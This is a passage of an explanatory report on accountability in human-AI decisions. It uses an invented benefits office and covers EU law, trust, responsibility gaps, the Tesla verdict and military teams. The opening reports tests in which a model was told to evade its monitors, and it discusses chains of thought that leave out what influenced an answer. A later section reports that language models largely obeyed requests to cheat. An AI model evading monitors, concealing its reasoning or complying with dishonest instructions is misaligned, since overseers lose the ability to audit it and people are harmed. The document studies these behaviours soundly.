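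These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

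A model's chain of thought may still be worth keeping. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post in which the evaluation organisation METR argues that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. This is plausible for long calculations, because a model that has to write out the steps will usually leave traces of them, whereas it can follow a simple hint without writing anything.

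In the benefits office, the AI is more likely to leave out something that influenced its proposal than to commit sabotage. It might treat claimants from one district more harshly while its reasoning mentions only income. An auditor can test for this without relying on the reasoning, by changing the address on a set of past claims and running them again. The office can use the written reasoning to find errors, such as "£400 a week", but should not take clean reasoning as evidence that nothing else affected the proposal.

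### What the law requires, and from when

European law divides the relevant duties between the AI Act and the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, gives the dates that apply to a system that assesses eligibility for benefits.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
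| AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers must tell organisations that use the system about its accuracy and limits, and how to collect and interpret its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and users must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the user must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
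| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, an organisation must give meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Already in force |

A public office whose system is in use before December 2027 may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly in the meantime.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendments left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those don't take effect until December 2027. A claimant who asked for an explanation today could therefore face a dispute over whether the right already covers the office's system.

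The logging rules also leave out most of what the officer contributes. Article 12 concerns events in the AI system, and only remote biometric identification systems must log who checked a result. A benefits office could therefore comply without recording the officer's first answer in any case.

The Court of Justice explained what the GDPR right involves in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome could help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs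 the two sides' interests.

The office could explain the AI's part of a benefits decision by rerunning the claim with a lower income to see whether the AI's output changes. It can't repeat this test on the officer, because she already knows the case. It could give altered copies of the claim to her colleagues, but their answers would show only what they would have decided themselves.

### Decisions that a human formally made

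The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an office might avoid it by having an officer sign each decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, that defence is weak if the officer nearly always follows the AI and stronger if she judges each claim herself. The decision record is the best evidence of which she does, so an office with inattentive reviewers has a reason not to keep that record.

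Article 86 closes much of this gap. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article covers decisions based on an AI's output even when a human is in the loop. The claimant can ask what role the AI played, but the article does not clearly entitle them to know how the officer weighed the AI's proposal. An explanation such as "An AI assessed your income and an officer reviewed the result" might be accurate whether the officer spent an hour or two seconds on the file.

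The Act's rules on chatbots and synthetic content don't require an office to describe the AI's part in a letter that an officer signed. These rules have largely applied since 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

### Whether disclosure lowers trust

People who disclose that they used AI can lose others' trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge professors, analysts, managers and others who make this disclosure. Participants consistently trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded differently and when it was mandatory. It was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

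An office that cares only about being trusted would conceal its use of AI if discovery seemed unlikely. Suppose disclosure lowers the office's score on a trust scale by 10 points, and being found out lowers it by 20. Concealment then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Decision records and outside audits raise that chance, and a legal duty to disclose removes the choice for offices that obey it. Officers have the same incentive to understate how much they used the AI, which is another reason to have software log the AI's proposal instead of asking officers to report it.

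The experiments measured trust but did not show whether people were right to withdraw it. A claimant who trusts the office less may appeal against a wrong refusal they would otherwise have accepted. The office should worry less about losing trust than about being tempted to reassure people by overstating the human's part, for example by writing that an officer "fully reviewed" a claim when she read only the summary.

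### Coordination transparency

Records of single decisions can miss problems that arise between several systems. Jeremiah Bohr addresses these in *Coordination Transparency* (2026), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. He argues that current rules can create "governance illusions", in which a screen suggests that people are in control while machines coordinate beyond their effective reach. His remedy is to make the interactions visible and steerable as they happen, through four components. The benefits office could adapt them as follows:

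- *Interaction logging* would record what the AI, the officers and any outside agents send each other.
- *Live coordination monitoring* would raise an alert if, for example, officers suddenly began to accept nearly every refusal.
- *Intervention hooks* would let a supervisor pause one type of refusal without stopping the whole system.
- *Boundary conditions* would forbid certain actions in advance, such as a refusal when the payslip and the tax record disagree.

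OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the article reports that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by an average of 15% when they adopted pricing software, but only where all the local stations had adopted it. An auditor who examined one station's prices might have found nothing wrong.

Something similar could happen to the benefits office if claimants used AI agents to write their claims. The agents might learn that a phrase often leads to a grant and start using it in every claim. The office's AI might then treat the phrase as a sign of fraud and propose refusing honest claimants. Each decision record would contain a plausible reason, so someone would notice the pattern only by comparing the exchanges across many claims.

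The proposal is harder to apply inside a centaur. Software can log every message between two agents, but part of the officer's side of the interaction happens in her head. The proposal would also mean recording much more about staff and claimants than a decision record does. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early adopters building systems with several agents, and report in *So There’s a Catch-22 Here* that even the meaning of transparency is unsettled for these systems.

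OwnYourAI's summary lists stress tests and long-term studies as next steps, so it is still unknown whether live monitoring would prevent harm. Live monitoring would also need regulators with access to interaction logs and the expertise to analyse them. A small benefits office could start by comparing its existing decision records across claims each month, and add live alerts only if it has someone with the authority to pause the AI and the time to investigate.

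## Assigning responsibility for the joint decision

A decision record can show that the AI proposed a refusal and that an officer signed it twelve minutes later, but not who should answer to the claimant if the refusal was wrong. An organisation that doesn't decide this until something goes wrong can fail in two opposite ways.

One risk is that nobody answers for the decision. The officer says the AI misread the payslip, the supplier says its contract requires a human check, and the head of office says they never saw the claim. All three may be right. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, where someone has been harmed but nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

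The nearest human can also take the blame for something she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Both dangers were present in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, recounts what US crash investigators found. The software detected the woman six seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had designed the car not to make an emergency stop unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver wasn't paying enough attention. Parks asks who was in a position to recognise the danger and respond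 competently, and concludes that nobody was. An inquiry limited to the last few seconds would have blamed the driver.

### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

In another case, a federal jury in Florida had to divide fault between a driver and Tesla, the maker of his driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

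The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but it gave no warning and did not brake. It hit the SUV and pushed it into two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, yet its software allowed the function on this road. Over three months, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

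In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the total Tesla was ordered to pay doesn't reflect its share of the fault.

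The percentages are a judgement about fault and do not measure how much each party caused the crash. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or mitigated it. The effect of a better design is less clear, because even the plaintiffs' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

Business groups have supported Tesla's appeal. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. According to the brief, none of these features was standard at the time, and the last could make a car brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026)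 objects to punishing a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that the Tesla driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to vacate it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

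The strikeouts are a warning for the invented benefits office, whatever the appeals court decides. If the office's records show that an officer regularly signs refusals too fast to have read them, it will find it hard to argue later that her review was its safeguard.

### Four answers to who is responsible

The simplest answer is to hold the officer who signs responsible. She knows she is the last person who can stop a wrong letter, and the claimant has one name to turn to. The Florida order makes a similar point, that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in its last five seconds. But the officer can't correct errors she can't see. If the AI skipped a handwritten page and she only has time to read the summary, blaming her won't prevent the next error. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns that a human can be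 formally responsible for a decision while relying too heavily on the machine.

Others would hold **the organisation that designed the unit** responsible. The office chose the AI, decided what appears on the screen and set the officers' workload. It also sees all 1,000 claims a month, so it can notice a pattern that an officer with 200 claims would miss. The main objection, raised by Tesla's supporters, is that a designer held responsible for every misuse has to answer for other people's carelessness. An officer might confuse two files because she isn't concentrating, even though her employer may have done everything reasonable to prevent it. She also has less reason to check if she is never held responsible for anything.

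A third view **shares responsibility by degree of control**, as the jury did. The earlier figures for the benefits office show why this is attractive. The pair gets 90 claims wrong a month:

| What went wrong (invented figures) | Wrong letters | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer changed a correct proposal | 20 | Officer |
| She missed an error in material she had read | 34 | Officer |
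| The AI's summary was wrong, and she had no time to open the file | 36 | Whoever decided that officers would work from summaries |

Blaming either the officers or the head of office for all 90 errors would be unfair. But each person's control over a single decision can rarely be measured as a percentage. Shares that must add up to 100% also shrink as more people become involved. If the supplier, the head of office, the team leader and the officer each take 25%, the claimant has to pursue four people, and each can blame the others for the remaining 75%. Compensation can be divided this way, but if two people could each have stopped a wrongful refusal, each owes the claimant a full explanation of why they didn't.

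The most radical answer is that **the pair is itself an agent**. Parks treats agency in human-AI teams as emerging when computing power, human attention and accountability come together. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that control is better understood as a product of human-AI collaboration than as human supervision alone. Treating the pair as an agent fits decisions that neither member would have made separately, such as a refusal that the AI bases on an officer's mistake.

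However, a pair can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its job, and it no longer exists once the officer moves to another department. Saying that "the pair decided" could widen the responsibility gap. Parks also wants to avoid this, and argues that a decision loses moral legitimacy if no recognisable human can apologise, explain or repair the harm. The idea of a joint agent is useful for testing, because accuracy is a property of the pair, but responsibility must be assigned to named people.

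### Tracking and tracing

Naming someone does not establish that humans were in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control* of an autonomous system:

- *Tracking*: the whole system, including its human operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
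- *Tracing*: people can trace an outcome back to at least one human, in design or operation, who understands what the system can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose the benefits office refuses claim 530. The claimant earns £400 a month, but the AI read this as £400 a week, and the officer signed after reading only the summary.

The decision fails the tracking condition. The benefit is meant to help people who can't afford their rent, so the relevant fact is how much the claimant earns. The office would have been right to refuse her if she had earned £400 a week, but she earned about a quarter of that and it still refused. The office can test for such failures by changing the pay period on past claims and having officers decide them with the AI. Testing the AI alone would not be enough, because tracking concerns the whole system and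 an attentive officer might have corrected the mistake.

Tracing fails too, because neither of the two people closely involved has both the relevant knowledge and a sense of responsibility. The officer knows that the claimant will hold her responsible, but nobody has told her that the AI confuses pay periods. The head of office has read about this weakness in the supplier's test results, but believes that an officer alone is responsible for any mistake she signs.

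Formally making the head of the office responsible for errors about pay periods would satisfy tracing, but the claimant would still be without her money because the decision wouldn't track her income. Telling officers about the weakness and giving them time to open the payslip would improve both tracing and tracking.

The two conditions don't specify how reliably a system has to track reasons, or which reasons should prevail when saving public money conflicts with preventing hardship. Tsamados and colleagues discuss a proposal to define the circumstances in which a system may operate and to name the human who takes over outside them. The benefits office, for example, might bar the AI from handling claims with handwritten documents. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such circumstances in a complex environment. A partial list is still useful, since the office already knows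 some of the AI's weaknesses.

### When nobody gives the order

Tracing is harder if the person in charge never has to spell out what the AI should do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more in that situation. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it, and instructed it in one of three ways. In the first experiment, with 597 people, the share who were honest fell sharply as the instructions became less explicit:

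| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Machine, with an exact rule for each roll | 75% |
| Machine, trained on examples that the participant chose | 50% |
| Machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. The last figure depends partly on the definition, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as at least a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

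In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and did not ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and the amounts of money at stake were tiny, so the rates may not apply to current systems or to serious decisions.

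The mechanism is still a concern for the benefits office, because the head could instruct the AI to "keep spending under control" without ordering a wrongful refusal. A clerk might object to such an instruction, but the AI might become stricter, and the officers would see only well-argued refusals. Whoever sets the goal should therefore answer for its effects. Before adopting the instruction, the office can run the same past claims through the AI with and without it. If the AI proposes 270 refusals instead of 250, someone has to look at every claim that changed and decide whether the new outcome is right.

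### How fear of blame distorts overrides

An officer who expects to take the blame may protect herself instead of the claimant. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that a proposed refusal is wrong. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as an undeserved payment, she should override when

3*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above 25%. But suppose her manager blames her four times as severely for a wrong override as for wrongly accepting the AI's proposal. To minimise blame, she should override only when

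*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

which means above 80%. On every refusal that she thinks is between 25% and 80% likely to be wrong, her own interest conflicts with the claimant's.

Experiments suggest that people judge someone more harshly for going against an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on appointed medical experts. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer, in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants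 then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

The average ratings are easiest to interpret when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
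| German doctors (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. This helps explain why people in Tacconelli and colleagues' study judged accepting and rejecting *nonstandard* advice about equally. A doctor who rejects it loses some approval for disagreeing with the AI, but regains most of it by giving standard care.

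The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and two of the German comparisons at the same dose could be due to chance. Participants read a short story and did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. They also found most of the decisions fairly reasonable. A real doctor who knows none of this may still think agreeing with the AI is safer.

The risk of a lawsuit can also lead people to act on AI warnings they consider false. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a missed finding once someone has pointed it out and the jurors can see it. The article attributes much of this to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images. A mark the radiologist dismissed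 could then become evidence against her, so she may order a further test she considers unnecessary.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias, which a benefits office can reduce when it investigates complaints. The investigator should first read the original file without knowing the AI's proposal or the final outcome, and write down what a careful officer could have concluded from it in the time available. She should look at what happened only after that. If the officer had a sound reason at the time, the office should not penalize her for a bad result, whether she accepted the proposal or overrode it.

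### Centaurs and minotaurs

Military teams are a hard case because decisions can be fast and lethal and soldiers already work in a chain of command. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has promoted "centaur warfighting", in which humans command and machines extend human abilities. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think that future teams are more likely to be "minotaurs", in which an AI directs humans who do the physical work, because software may become better at processing battlefield information than robots are at moving through rubble or searching a house.

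A centaur commander can answer for an attack if she has enough time and information to judge it, but that condition is hard to meet. Tsamados and colleagues describe the US Patriot missile system, which has a history of attacking friendly forces and detecting "ghost targets". An Army investigation found missing training standards, unclear procedures for autonomous operation, and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air. The operators were formally supervising the system, but this did not ensure that they controlled it.

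In a minotaur team, where the AI directs the humans, the soldier who fires may know only that the AI told her to. Holding her solely responsible would make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. The commander who placed her under the AI's direction and whoever approved the system for that use are better candidates. But the soldier can't be relieved of all responsibility, because she may be the only person who sees that the "fighter" in front of her is a child. In the die-roll experiments, human agents were far more likely than machines to refuse a dishonest request. Cheating for a few cents is very different from combat, but the result is a reason to protect the soldier's right to refuse and to give her a way to report what she sees.

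Scharre's model is easier to reconcile with accountability, but that doesn't make it the better prediction. There is little public evidence on how often combat units already take directions from an AI, and one force could contain both arrangements. A commander might use an AI to plan an operation while soldiers on the ground receive its instructions directly. The classic ten-level scale of automation, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, runs from a human who does nearly everything to a computer that does the whole job, but none of its levels has the computer giving orders to a human.

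The benefits office has a mild version of the same problem. The officer can change every outcome, but the AI's sorting determines how long she spends on each claim. To that extent, the AI directs her work, so someone who can change the sorting must be accountable for it.

### Allocating responsibility before something goes wrong

The arguments above support giving different people responsibility for different things, as long as each has the power to do what their responsibility requires. The invented office could allocate it like this:

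| Responsibility | Who answers | Power needed | Sign that the power is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: which AI to use, its goals, and what officers see | Head of office | Can change the workflow or switch off the AI | The supplier can update the model without asking |
| Staffing: time, training and number of officers | Operations manager | Can add staff or lower the monthly target | Someone else sets the target |
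| Single decision | Officer who signs | Can open the file, take more time and change the outcome | She needs permission to override |
| Redress: explaining, correcting and compensating | Review officer who did not decide the claim | Can reopen claims and pay what the office owes | She has to wait for an appeal |

The supplier should be responsible to the office for disclosing known weaknesses and announcing changes. A contract can let the office recover money from the supplier, but claimants should not have to find out which company made the AI.

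To set up the allocation and check it, the office can take these steps:

1. Write one person's name and a deputy's beside each responsibility. A committee can advise, but a claimant needs someone who can reply.
2. Ask each person to describe what they answer for, without showing them the table. If two people each think the other is responsible, the office has found a gap.
3. Take 20 recent wrong letters, including some that nobody appealed against. For each, ask who could have prevented the error with the information, time and authority they had that day.
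4. Compare the answers with the names in the table. If nobody could have prevented an error, there is a responsibility gap. If the table blames someone who could not have prevented it, that person is a moral crumple zone.
5. Give the named person the missing power, or move the responsibility to whoever has it.
6. Test redress with a real error. If the AI misread one monthly wage as weekly, the review officer should be able to find other refusals with the same mistake, correct them and tell those claimants what happened.

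In the third step, about 8 of the 20 letters would probably contain an error that came from a summary, and the officer had no time to open the original file. The head of office and the operations manager could show the officer the original payslip and give her time to read it, which would make her responsible for any such errors she missed. If they don't, they should record that they are responsible for these errors.
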